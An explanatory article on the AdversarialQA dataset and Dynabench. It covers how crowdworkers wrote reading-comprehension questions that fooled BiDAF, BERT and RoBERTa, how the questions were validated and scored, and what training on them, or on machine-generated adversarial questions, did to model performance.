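# Beat the AI, AdversarialQA and the Dynabench question answering task

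## How the questions were collected, 2019 to 2020

AdversarialQA is a collection of 36,000 English reading questions for training and testing AI models that answer questions about a text. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small online jobs) wrote the questions while an AI model tried to answer them, and a question counted only if the model got it wrong. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) did this at University College London with three models of increasing strength and kept 12,000 questions for each. They wanted to know how training on such questions affects a model, and whether the questions remain useful once stronger models arrive.

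The questions were collected after an earlier benchmark, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), had stopped being very informative. SQuAD holds over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages, with no model involved. In *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues expected the last part of the gap between machines and people to be hard to close. But *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows the best score passing the human one in September 2018, 25 months after the first entry it lists. A month later, *BERT* (2018), the paper on Google's language model of that name, reported a test score of 93.2, against 91.2 for people.

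Few researchers concluded that machines now read better than humans. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dynabench* that models that beat people on a benchmark still failed on simple examples built to probe them. Bartolo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models did well using only surface cues, such as the words a question shares with a sentence or the kind of answer it calls for. For example, one passage calls Sayyid Abul Ala Maududi an "important early twentieth-century figure in the Islamic revival in India". A program can match words to answer a question that asks who was an important early figure in the Islamic revival in India.

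AdversarialQA later became round 1 of the question answering task on Dynabench, an open-source web platform where people write examples to test AI models. In each round, annotators try to fool one or more fixed models, and other people check the examples that worked. Researchers can then use the results to train stronger models for the next round.

### The task and how to score it

In extractive question answering, a model gets a passage and a question and must mark a continuous stretch of words in the passage as its answer. It cannot rephrase the passage or combine words from separate places. This makes scoring simple, because a program only has to compare two stretches of the same text.

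There are two usual scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer has *h* words, the model's answer has *m* words, and they share *c* words, then

F1 = 100 × 2c / (h + m)

which is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that the model found. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of one person marking "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The EM is zero. The F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 67. Most of the disagreement between people on SQuAD was of this harmless sort, over where an answer begins and ends.

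### Three models to beat

Bartolo and colleagues chose three models for people to write questions against, spanning the shift from recurrent neural networks to transformers. BiDAF, from 2017, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word after another. BERT is a transformer, which relates all the words of a text to each other at once, and it learned from a large body of ordinary text before it was trained to answer questions. RoBERTa, from 2019, keeps BERT's design, but its general training was longer and better tuned. The researchers used the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

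BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa were then trained on SQuAD. On its validation questions, BiDAF reached an F1 of 77.5, BERT 90.3 and RoBERTa 93.6. By this standard measure, BiDAF was well below human performance, BERT was about level with it and RoBERTa was above it.

### From passage to accepted question

A worker opened the task and saw a passage picked at random from SQuAD. The instructions included a warning that the AI was quite smart and advice not to reuse the passage's own words. Questions were supposed to have only one valid answer and to be about the passage's meaning rather than its layout, so "What is the title?" was not allowed. The worker typed a question and highlighted the shortest part of the passage that answered it.

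The model received the passage and question and returned a span of the passage as its answer. Software then computed the F1 score between the model's answer and the worker's. If the score was above 40, the model won, and the worker had to reword the question or think of another. Otherwise the worker won, and the software kept the passage, question and worker's answer for later checks.

The model wins if its answer has an F1 score above 40 against the worker's answer. Requiring an exact match would let the worker win over trivial differences. For example, if the worker marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the answers share two words and have lengths of two and three, so the F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80, and the model wins. Another SQuAD passage lists forms of precipitation, ending in "snow, graupel and hail". If the worker marks "graupel" and the model answers with that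 whole four-word phrase, the F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 4), or exactly 40, and the worker narrowly wins. If the model had left off "hail", it would have scored 50 and won. In general, the model wins when the number of shared words is more than a fifth of the two answers' combined length.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) used the same threshold in a larger study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, but they counted an answer as wrong only when it scored below 40. The model's answer to the graupel question, which scored exactly 40, would have counted as correct in their study.

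The software judged the model's answer by comparing it with the worker's, and couldn't check whether the worker's answer was correct. A worker could therefore win by highlighting the wrong words, or by asking a question with two good answers if the model picked the other one. Unfair questions could pass as easily as clever ones, possibly with less effort. Keeping them out depended on screening workers and on later checks.

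### Workers, pay and cost

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to be in Canada, the UK or the US, with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The researchers also tried restricting the work to people with Amazon's "Master" status, but this made no substantial difference to quality and reduced the rate of work by nearly 90%.

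New workers took a training session that also tested whether they qualified. They wrote questions for two given answers, marked the answers to two given questions, wrote one question and answer of their own, and finally did a full task against BiDAF. The researchers read the results themselves and passed 752 of the 1,386 workers who finished the session.

After each batch, the researchers reviewed a sample of each qualified worker's tasks. The sample size was 5 × log₁₀(n) + 1, rounded down, where *n* was the number of tasks the worker had done. That meant 6 of the first 10 tasks but 11 of the first 100, so the share reviewed was smallest for the most productive workers. Ninety-nine workers fell below 80% acceptable and lost the qualification, and the researchers discarded everything they had written.

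Workers earned a flat $2.00 per task, which consisted of writing up to five questions that beat the model. The mean task took a little over 9 minutes against BiDAF, 12 against BERT and 11 and a half against RoBERTa. Workers therefore earned about $13 an hour against BiDAF, but only $10 to $10.50 against the two stronger models. The whole project, including training and validation, cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question in the final dataset.

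Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for any five questions and added 15 cents for each one that fooled the model, so workers were paid even for questions the model answered correctly. In the "Beat the AI" task, such questions earned nothing, which gave workers more reason both to keep trying to fool the model and to submit unclear questions.

Workers won 59.4% of their attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. These drops of 12 and 3 points are close to the gaps between the models' F1 scores on SQuAD, though three models are too few to draw a conclusion from. RoBERTa had outscored people on SQuAD, but non-experts on a crowdwork site still beat it in almost half their attempts, on the same passages SQuAD uses.

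For each model, the researchers kept 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation (tuning a model and comparing versions) and 1,000 for the final test. They wrote no new passages, and they divided the passages the same way in every dataset so that no test passage could appear in a model's training data. SQuAD's official test set is not public, so they split its validation set in two and used one half as a test set.

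### How the questions changed

One question in the BiDAF set is "In a letter who did Luther credit for his union with Katharina?" The passage says that Martin Luther married Katharina von Bora and wrote to Wenceslaus Link that "the Lord has plunged me into marriage". NLP-progress' *Question answering*, a page that tracks datasets in the field, gives the answer as "the Lord". The words "letter", "credit" and "union" do not appear in the passage. A program that looks for a person's name near a mention of writing would pick Link.

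The RoBERTa set has a question about the painter Tamara de Lempicka: "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" One sentence of the passage names her husband, Tadeusz Łempicki, and the next mentions Art Deco but refers to her only as "she". The reader has to combine the two sentences, which researchers call multi-hop inference.

To see how typical such questions were, Bartolo and colleagues labelled questions from each set by what they required of a reader, using thirteen categories that ranged from plain lookup to comparison, negation and reasoning about time. Questions written against a model were generally harder to answer by finding a sentence that states the answer. Paraphrase, comparison, outside knowledge and multi-hop inference were also more common in these questions.

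Word counts are consistent with the labels. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set, 2.1 in the BERT set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Questions are about ten words long in all four. Compared with SQuAD, the other three sets have fewer "when" and "how" questions and more "which", "where" and "why" questions. Fewer of their answers are dates, names or numbers, which models are good at identifying by type.

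Most of the change in wording came with the first and weakest model, BiDAF. Questions written against BiDAF shared 0.8 fewer words with the passage than questions written with no model, and moving from BiDAF to RoBERTa cut the overlap by another 0.2. The instruction to avoid the passage's words doesn't explain the first drop, because SQuAD's workers had the same instruction, on a page that also disabled copy and paste. Watching a model get the answer right reduced the overlap more than being told to paraphrase.

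That comparison still doesn't isolate the model's effect, since SQuAD's workers were different people, on different pay, four years earlier. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning workers to write with or without a model in the loop. The kinds of question shifted on their passages too, with those written against a model requiring numerical reasoning more often.

### Harder questions or worse ones?

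*AUDITA* (2026), a paper on a later dataset of questions about audio, states that an adversarial question should be hard for computers and relatively easy for people. A dataset that is hard for both may be too difficult. By that standard AdversarialQA has a problem, because people did worse on it as the model in the loop got stronger.

Bartolo and colleagues had at least three other workers answer each validation and test question after seeing it with its passage. A question counted as answerable if at least one of their answers matched the original. The researchers removed all other questions from those two sets, along with all work by anyone who had less than half of their questions count as answerable. To get a human score, they compared one randomly chosen validator's answer to each question with the original answer.

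| Set | Questions answerable | Human EM, test | Human F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF set | 87.95% | 62.6 | 78.5 |
| BERT set | 85.41% | 63.9 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa set | 82.63% | 58.7 | 73.7 |

The obvious explanation is that the questions became harder. To beat RoBERTa, a worker has to write questions that require more steps of inference or more outside knowledge. Validators paid per item will sometimes make mistakes on these questions that a careful reader would not, which may be acceptable.

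Another possible explanation is that the questions became noisier. Some of the published questions seem flawed. On the project's own site, AdversarialQA, a question from the BERT set refers to Kenya's proposed constitution as "a radical divergence from the previous set of guidelines", and the rest of the sentence is no clearer. The wording makes the question hard to read without testing reading comprehension. In the *Dataset Card for Dynabench.QA* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, a question from the RoBERTa set asks which of the organic compounds in the article contains nitrogen. The reference answer is "amides", but the passage also lists acetamide and DMF, which both contain nitrogen. A validator who knew some chemistry could choose either of those and be recorded as having failed. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) lists similar flaws, in which a machine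 gets a question wrong because the question is ambiguous, subjective or based on false premises.

Part of the drop probably also comes from the kinds of answers involved, since people agree less about some kinds than others, however plain the question is. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured a human F1 of 93.9 for dates and 95.4 for names of persons, against 88.3 for common noun phrases and 82.4 for verb phrases. AdversarialQA has fewer dates and names of persons, and more common noun phrases and verb phrases. Its answers also grew from an average of 2.9 words in the BiDAF set to 3.2 in the RoBERTa set, which leaves more room for disagreement about where an answer starts and ends. These differences make its human scores hard to compare with SQuAD's 91.2, as does the scoring, because the SQuAD figure takes the best match among several reference answers and AdversarialQA has only one.

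The one-in-three rule cannot distinguish difficult questions from ambiguous ones. If only a third of validators get a fair question right, the chance that all three miss it is (2/3)³, so the rule discards about 30% of such questions. If a bad question has two equally good answers and validators split evenly between them, the chance that all three choose the unmarked one is (1/2)³, so the rule keeps 87.5% of such questions. The rule does remove questions whose marked answer is plainly wrong, since nobody will agree with it. Bartolo and colleagues write that stronger models make quality and difficulty harder to separate, that the check will sometimes discard valid questions, and that its main purpose was to make the three sets comparable.

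Evidence from outside the project suggests that questions can fool a machine without confusing people. For *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), trivia enthusiasts wrote questions for Quizbowl, an academic quiz competition, while seeing a model's guesses and the words that led to each guess. In a live test, human players got 89.7% of these questions right and 84.2% of ordinary ones. The difference in accuracy could have been due to chance, but the players also buzzed in earlier on the adversarial questions. Unlike the workers on "Beat the AI", however, these writers were experts at writing quiz questions, and they could give up on fooling the model and submit a question it had answered.

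The closest thing to a proper control is *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022), published two years after AdversarialQA. The study randomly assigned crowdworkers to write multiple-choice questions either against a model or without one. Validators confirmed 92.0% of the ordinary questions and 88.7% of the adversarial ones. On the confirmed questions, human accuracy fell from 89.0% on ordinary questions to 85.7% on adversarial ones. The average accuracy of eight models that the workers had never written against fell much further, from 81.6% to 67.4%. On questions where both validators agreed with the writer, the human gap shrank to 2 points and the models' gap stayed at almost 15.

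Multiple-choice questions leave no room for disagreement about where an answer starts and ends, so these numbers do not apply directly to AdversarialQA. Still, they suggest that the questions are most likely both harder and noisier, with real difficulty for machines probably much the larger factor. The published scores don't show how much of the decline on AdversarialQA itself is due to noise. Measuring that would require experts to examine the failed questions one at a time.

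Validators also never saw most of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues sent them about a fifth of all their questions, while Bartolo and colleagues sent them all of the validation and test questions but none of the 30,000 training questions. The only quality controls on those training questions were the screening, the spot checks and the removal of the worst workers. If these questions resemble the validated ones, roughly one in eight in the BiDAF set and one in six in the RoBERTa set have an answer that three other readers would all have missed.

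## What training on the questions did for models

A model may fail a question only because it never trained on similar ones. Bartolo and colleagues therefore trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa on the new questions and measured how their performance changed, both on AdversarialQA and on questions people wrote with no model involved.

### The same model with a new seed

The first experiment used no new training data. The researchers retrained each model on SQuAD ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. On the validation questions, the original copies, which workers had played against, scored an EM of zero by design. The retrained copies averaged 10.7 for BiDAF, 19.7 for BERT and 15.7 for RoBERTa.

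None of the new copies had seen an adversarial question. They did better because workers had looked for questions that one particular copy got wrong, and some of its mistakes came from chance in its training. Another copy with the same overall score gets some of those questions right.

On the test questions of the RoBERTa set, a RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions from that set reached an F1 of 41.0. The fairest comparison is with a RoBERTa trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, which scored 22.1, so the gain is about 19 points. Comparing with the original RoBERTa, which scored 5.9, would overstate the gain at 35 points, because retraining on SQuAD alone raises the score to 26.7.

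Most of the difficulty carried over to the new copies, which still failed to match the reference answer on at least 80% of the questions. Bartolo and colleagues suggest making workers beat several models at once, so that the data depends less on the quirks of any one model.

### Training on one set and testing on another

Next, the researchers trained each model on 10,000 questions from a single source and tested it on all the others. For the SQuAD comparison they took questions about the same passages that AdversarialQA uses, so that neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages could explain a difference. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten runs:

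| Trained on 10,000 questions from | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP subset | NaturalQuestions subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

On the RoBERTa set, training on questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly raised the score from 22.1 to 39.9. Training on questions that RoBERTa itself had answered wrongly raised it to 41.0, and the 1.1-point difference could be chance. Questions collected with BiDAF gave almost the whole gain even though BiDAF was far weaker than RoBERTa. This was good news for anyone paying for such data, because the model used to collect it will always fall behind newer models, and the data can apparently still improve them.

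The BiDAF set was the best of the three for training in all the other columns of the table. BERT also did best when trained on it, even when tested on the RoBERTa set (42.5, against 41.2 after training on the RoBERTa set). Bartolo and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on the RoBERTa set memorises the peculiarities of those questions. Noise may also contribute, since validators could answer fewer of the questions in that set. Adding all 87,599 SQuAD training questions reversed the order. On the RoBERTa set, RoBERTa scored 45.9 after training on SQuAD and the RoBERTa set, 42.4 after SQuAD and the BiDAF set, and 26.7 after SQuAD alone.

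BiDAF itself learned very little from the BiDAF set. After training on it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on that set's test questions and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 15.7 and 54.3 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Bartolo and colleagues infer an inherent limit on what BiDAF can learn from such questions. This is probably because BERT and RoBERTa had already learned a lot about English from ordinary text, while BiDAF had to learn much more from the 10,000 training questions. Those questions contained few simple patterns to learn, because workers had made them hard to answer by matching words. More data helped a little. BiDAF scored 27.0 on the BiDAF set after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together, compared with 21.3 after training on SQuAD alone.

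### The cost on ordinary questions

Training on adversarial questions made RoBERTa worse at SQuAD, and the drop was larger when the model in the loop was stronger. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 82.8 to 80.0 when trained on the BiDAF set, to 75.1 on the BERT set and to 72.1 on the RoBERTa set. BERT's scores fell by almost the same amounts.

The questions had become less like SQuAD's. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those in the BiDAF set. Bartolo and colleagues also leave open the possibility that BERT and RoBERTa learn poorly from data designed to beat them, and that a stronger model would learn more from the RoBERTa set.

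Adding the full SQuAD training data removed the loss. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD alone, and between 86.5 and 86.7 with any one of the adversarial sets added. This is a fairly easy test, though, because most of the training questions come from the same source as the test questions.

Two outside datasets gave a better measure of how well the training generalized. DROP contains adversarial questions that workers wrote with BiDAF in the loop, many of which ask for comparisons. NaturalQuestions contains questions that people typed into Google. The researchers kept only questions whose answer is a single span of the passage, which left 1,418 test questions from DROP and 982 from NaturalQuestions.

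On DROP, training on any of the three adversarial sets gave much higher scores than training on SQuAD. The BiDAF set did best, with 55.4 against 39.4 for SQuAD. DROP's questions were also written against BiDAF, and the BiDAF set has more comparison questions than the other two. On NaturalQuestions the differences were smaller. RoBERTa scored 62.8 after training on SQuAD and 66.9 after training on the BiDAF set, but its SQuAD score varied a lot between runs. BERT rose from 68.2 with SQuAD to 69.8 with the BiDAF set, whose questions had beaten the weakest model, and fell to 62.4 with the RoBERTa set, whose questions had beaten the strongest.

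RoBERTa did best when trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together. It scored 74.1 on the BiDAF set, 65.1 on the BERT set and 52.7 on the RoBERTa set. That was close to human performance on the BiDAF set but still 21 points below it on the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues saw a risk that sets collected against weak models become outdated as tests, even if they remain useful for training.

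### A randomised test

These comparisons can't separate the effect of the model in the loop from the other differences between SQuAD and AdversarialQA. In the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, one group of workers tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a newer transformer, and a third wrote questions with no model. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions from 741 people.

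The researchers then built three training sets for each model, matched so that a passage had the same number of questions in all three. If two of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT, for example, the "fooled" set contained those two. The "random" set contained any two of the five questions that workers had written while trying to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded. The "standard" set contained any two of the five written by the group with no model. Each BERT set had 11,330 training questions, and each ELECTRA set had 14,556.

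On AdversarialQA, training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BERT instead of standard questions raised its F1 from 55.0 to 61.9 on the BiDAF set, from 32.1 to 42.5 on the BERT set, and from 23.4 to 32.2 on the RoBERTa set. The benefit was not universal, since an ELECTRA model trained on questions written to fool ELECTRA did no better than one trained on standard questions.

The researchers also tested the models more broadly, on twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 contest on how well question answering carries over to new kinds of text. The datasets range from biomedical questions to trivia and school textbooks. Models usually did better on them after training on the standard questions. BERT did significantly better after standard training than after adversarial training on nine of the twelve, by more than 10 EM points on six. On the biomedical set, for example, its EM was 35.1 after training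 on the standard set and 23.5 after the fooled set. DROP was often an exception. RoBERTa scored 46.8 F1 on it after training on the fooled set and 38.9 after the standard set.

Models trained on the random set usually scored higher than those trained on the fooled set, on both AdversarialQA and MRQA. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may shape the data more than succeeding does. Another possible reason is that selecting questions a model got wrong also selects ones where the worker marked the wrong answer. Validators never saw most of the questions, so many of these errors could have remained.

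Mixing in other data didn't fully solve the problem either. RoBERTa trained on the original 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions averaged an F1 of about 59 over the twelve datasets. Adding the standard set raised the average to 61, and adding the random set raised it to 60, but adding the 11,000 questions in the fooled set lowered it to 56.

### How far the studies conflict

The two papers' results conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Both studies found that training on adversarial questions raised scores on other adversarial questions, including DROP, but lowered them on SQuAD. In the first study, RoBERTa scored 75.1 on SQuAD after training on questions that had beaten BERT, and 82.8 after training on ordinary questions. In the second, the corresponding scores were 77.6 and 82.2.

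The two studies disagree about ordinary questions from other datasets. Bartolo and colleagues (2020) report strong generalisation to data that people wrote without a model, but they base this only on SQuAD and NaturalQuestions. For RoBERTa trained on questions that had beaten BERT, they found a gain of 0.8 points on NaturalQuestions, whereas Kaushik and colleagues (2021) found a loss of 5. The 2020 study compared its questions with SQuAD's. The 2021 study used a much better control, questions from the same pool of workers on the same passages, and also tested on ten more datasets. However, it did not collect questions against any model as weak as BiDAF, and the BiDAF set had given the best results in 2020. The claim that questions written against a weak model do little harm therefore still rests on the 2020 comparison with SQuAD.

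A second randomised study, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite. It randomly assigned workers to many versions of the task, most of which offered machine-written suggestions. Two versions had no suggestions and differed in whether workers wrote their questions against a model. The researchers collected 2,000 questions from each of these two versions, trained ELECTRA on each set and tested it on the same twelve MRQA datasets. The average F1 was 52.0 after training on the ordinary questions and 58.8 after training on the adversarial ones. Adversarial training gave higher scores on all twelve datasets, although the lead on SQuAD was only 0.1, and SearchQA and DROP accounted for over 40% of the total gain.

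The table compares average F1 over the twelve datasets. The first two rows are for RoBERTa and the last is for ELECTRA.

| Study and model in the loop | Ordinary questions | Written to fool a model, successful or not | Only those that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, BERT | 57.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 |
| Kaushik and colleagues, ELECTRA | 59.5 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| *Models in the Loop*, ELECTRA | 52.0 | 58.8 | not tested |

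Workers in *Models in the Loop* could submit questions that the model had answered correctly, and validators confirmed that fewer than 2% of the submitted questions had fooled it. The study therefore belongs in the middle column, where Kaushik and colleagues found losses of only one or two points. "Beat the AI" accepted only questions that fooled the model, so it belongs in the last column, where the losses were largest. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from treating questions written to fool a model as if they had all fooled it.

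That still leaves a gap between a loss of one or two points and a gain of almost seven. The later study had three people validate every question, used longer passages and put a much stronger model in the loop. It was also smaller and reports only one score for each version, with no spread over repeated runs. The researchers suggest that adversarial questions help most when data is scarce, because they are more varied. When they added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the lead on MRQA shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0.

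The training may also have differed. ELECTRA scored 74.9 on SQuAD after training on 11,330 standard questions in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, but 84.9 after 2,000 in *Models in the Loop*. Different passages could explain some of the gap, but it is odd to score ten points lower with over five times the data. The earlier study's RoBERTa results are therefore probably more reliable than its ELECTRA results.

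Kiela and colleagues, who included Bartolo and Kaushik, had advised training models on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data and testing them on both. That advice remains sensible, though Kaushik's results suggest also keeping the questions that failed to fool the model.

### More rounds, and later uses

AdversarialQA was collected in single rounds, each against a fixed model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when collection continues for twenty rounds. They used a small version of a different task, deciding whether a passage implies a given statement, with ten passages and 550 new statements per round. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements,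 also with no model.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds and then levelled off. By round twenty, data from the group facing the updated model gave clearly better results, and data from the fixed-model group came in between. A model trained on the updated-model group's data got 84.4% of the expert test right, with 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary data. People got 93.2%. The early lead of ordinary data doesn't fit well with the idea that adversarial questions help most when data is scarce, though the task and passages were different. The gain from adversarial data held for new statements about the same ten passages, but on two outside datasets all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

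*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gives a mathematical reason why more rounds might not help. In its model, each round trains a classifier whose error rate is at most *ε* above the best possible, annotators find cases it gets wrong, and those cases join the training data for the next round. If a perfect classifier exists and the starting data resembles the target, a majority vote of the first three classifiers has an error of order *ε*². With *ε* at 10%, that is about 1%, up to a constant factor. Further progress is not guaranteed after three rounds, because later classifiers can lose what earlier ones learned. This is a worst-case result. Progress stalls on some distributions of examples but may continue on others, and Wallace and colleagues saw improvement well past round three.

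In theory, the outcome is worse when some labels are wrong. Annotators looking for a model's mistakes then increasingly collect examples where the model was right and the label was wrong, so the data represents the task less and less. This matches the poor results of the "fooled" sets and suggests that training questions need validation as much as test questions do.

In 2022 the DADC Workshop held a contest in which teams chose training data for a model. According to *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team could submit any 10,000 question-answer pairs, whether ordinary, adversarial or machine-written. The organisers would train five ELECTRA models on each submission and take the median score of the best three. This held the model and the amount of data constant, but the test questions all came from people trying to fool a model, so a winning dataset could still have made models worse on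 ordinary questions.

Chatbot developers adopted the same method for safety training. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, describes analysts who deliberately provoked harmful replies, and the developers used these conversations as training data. Most participants found common problems but not rare ones.

Much larger models at first still did worse on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports results for Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on two adversarial question answering sets, one from Dynabench. The models scored substantially lower on these sets than on ordinary questions, both before and after their final stage of training.

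## Multiplying the questions by machine, 2021

Collecting AdversarialQA had been expensive, and more questions were unlikely to be cheaper. Kiela and colleagues compared costs for a related task, deciding whether one text follows from another. Ordinary examples cost 50 to 64 cents each to write and check, and adversarial ones cost about a dollar. The researchers expected adversarial examples to cost more each round because workers need more attempts to fool a stronger model.

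Buying more human-written questions also looked like a poor investment. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) found that RoBERTa's gains flattened after training on about 5,000 to 6,000 human-written adversarial questions. The group, which included three of the five people behind "Beat the AI", then trained a model to imitate the human questions and write far more of them. Their main model used 314,811 of these machine-written questions. At AdversarialQA's price of 75 cents per question, that many human-written ones would have cost about $236,000.

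The machine-written questions helped where more human-written adversarial ones had stopped helping, possibly because they cover more passages. The 10,000 training questions in each AdversarialQA set come from only about 2,500 passages, while the machine-written questions average about 17 for each of SQuAD's 18,891 training passages.

*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, by Puri, Spring and colleagues, had already shown that a model trained only on synthetic questions and answers could be more accurate on SQuAD than one trained on SQuAD's own training questions. But SQuAD's questions are fairly easy to imitate, and nobody had yet used synthetic adversarial questions to make a model harder for people to fool.

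### From a passage to a training question

The pipeline chooses passages, picks possible answers in them, writes a question for each answer, and removes or corrects the bad results. One example passage in the paper is about the Master, a villain in the television series *Doctor Who*. It mentions that Derek Jacobi reintroduced the character in the 2007 episode "Utopia", that John Simm took over the role during that story, and that Michelle Gomez later played a female version called Missy.

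The researchers used passages from SQuAD's training set for the main model. For a larger variant, they added other Wikipedia passages after removing the 0.3% that shared a run of eight words with the test data.

Next, a model has to find stretches of text that someone might ask about, such as "Derek Jacobi". Programs that look for names or noun phrases can find some of these, but people also ask questions with other kinds of answers, and possible answers often overlap. In this passage, both "Utopia" and "the 2007 episode 'Utopia'" could be answers. The researchers therefore built self-attention labelling, a method that scores every possible span separately.

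The method uses RoBERTa to turn each word into two lists of numbers, one describing it as a possible start of an answer and one as a possible end. To score "Derek Jacobi", it takes the start list for "Derek" and the end list for "Jacobi", multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. It divides the total by the square root of the list length, which keeps long lists from producing extreme scores, and then converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. The method normally keeps spans with a probability above 0.5. Each start and end pair gets its own probability, so the method can keep spans that overlap.

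BART, a transformer that generates text, then receives the passage with the chosen answer and writes a question. The researchers trained several versions of BART on different sets of human-written questions. With "Derek Jacobi" as the answer, the version trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions wrote "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" The question is good but easy, since most of its words are in the passage. The version trained on all of AdversarialQA wrote "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires putting two events in order.

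Other generated questions were flawed. After training on the BiDAF set, BART generated "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" Simm played the Master, not the Doctor, and Jacobi came before him. After training on the RoBERTa set, it generated a question about who was the first actor to play the Master. The passage describes Jacobi's appearance as a reintroduction, so someone else must have played the part earlier.

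The researchers read 30 generated questions from each version and found that BART's complex questions were often well formed but paired with the wrong answer. BART was better at generating questions that needed outside knowledge than ones that required combining information from the passage.

### The vote of six models

The usual way to catch such mistakes is to have a question answering model answer each generated question, and to discard the question if its answer differs from the intended one. That is a problem when the aim is to produce hard questions, because a wrong answer may only mean that the question is hard. Bartolo and colleagues used six models instead of one, relying on the fact that copies trained with different random seeds make somewhat different mistakes. Their best rule was:

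- If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, keep the question and that answer.
- Otherwise, if at least two models agree with each other, keep the question but label it with the answer they share.
- If no two models agree, discard the question.

Suppose BART wrote a question for "Derek Jacobi", but three models answer "John Simm" and the other three all give different answers. The question stays in the data with "John Simm" as its answer. This often fixes a question that BART wrote for the wrong answer, but it can also attach an answer to a bad question. Two models might well answer "Michelle Gomez" when asked who replaced Simm as the Tenth Doctor, and the rule would then accept her as the answer, even though the question has none.

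The rule is lenient, since six similar models will rarely give six different answers. Their agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because they make many of the same mistakes. At least five of the models already give the intended answer to any question that passes unchanged. The synthetic questions are therefore adversarial mainly in style. BART learned from questions that had fooled a model, but the pipeline does not require BART's own questions to do so.

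Later methods search for a model's mistakes more directly. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes a system that gives the same document and question to a weak language model and a stronger one. Other models explain how the two answers differ, suggest an edit that would increase the difference, and rewrite the question. The system repeats this for a set number of steps. It avoids relying on a vote among near-identical models, but it needs a stronger model whose answers can serve as a reference. The stronger model's mistakes will look like weaknesses of the weaker model.

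### What each stage added

The answer finder recovered about 44% of the answers that people had marked in the test passages, and about 29% of the spans it picked matched one of those answers. The best alternative, which had BART list likely answers, recovered about 31% with a similar match rate. A low match rate isn't necessarily bad, because a passage contains many good answers that no worker asked about.

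To test question generation separately, the researchers had BART generate about 87,000 questions for answers that people had marked, and trained RoBERTa on these alone. The best results came from the BART version trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA. With its questions, RoBERTa scored 0.6 F1 points higher on the BERT set, and 6.6 higher on the RoBERTa set, than after training on the human-written SQuAD questions. BART had evidently learned some of the adversarial style. But on the BERT set, RoBERTa still scored 21.2 points lower than when trained on the human-written questions from both SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

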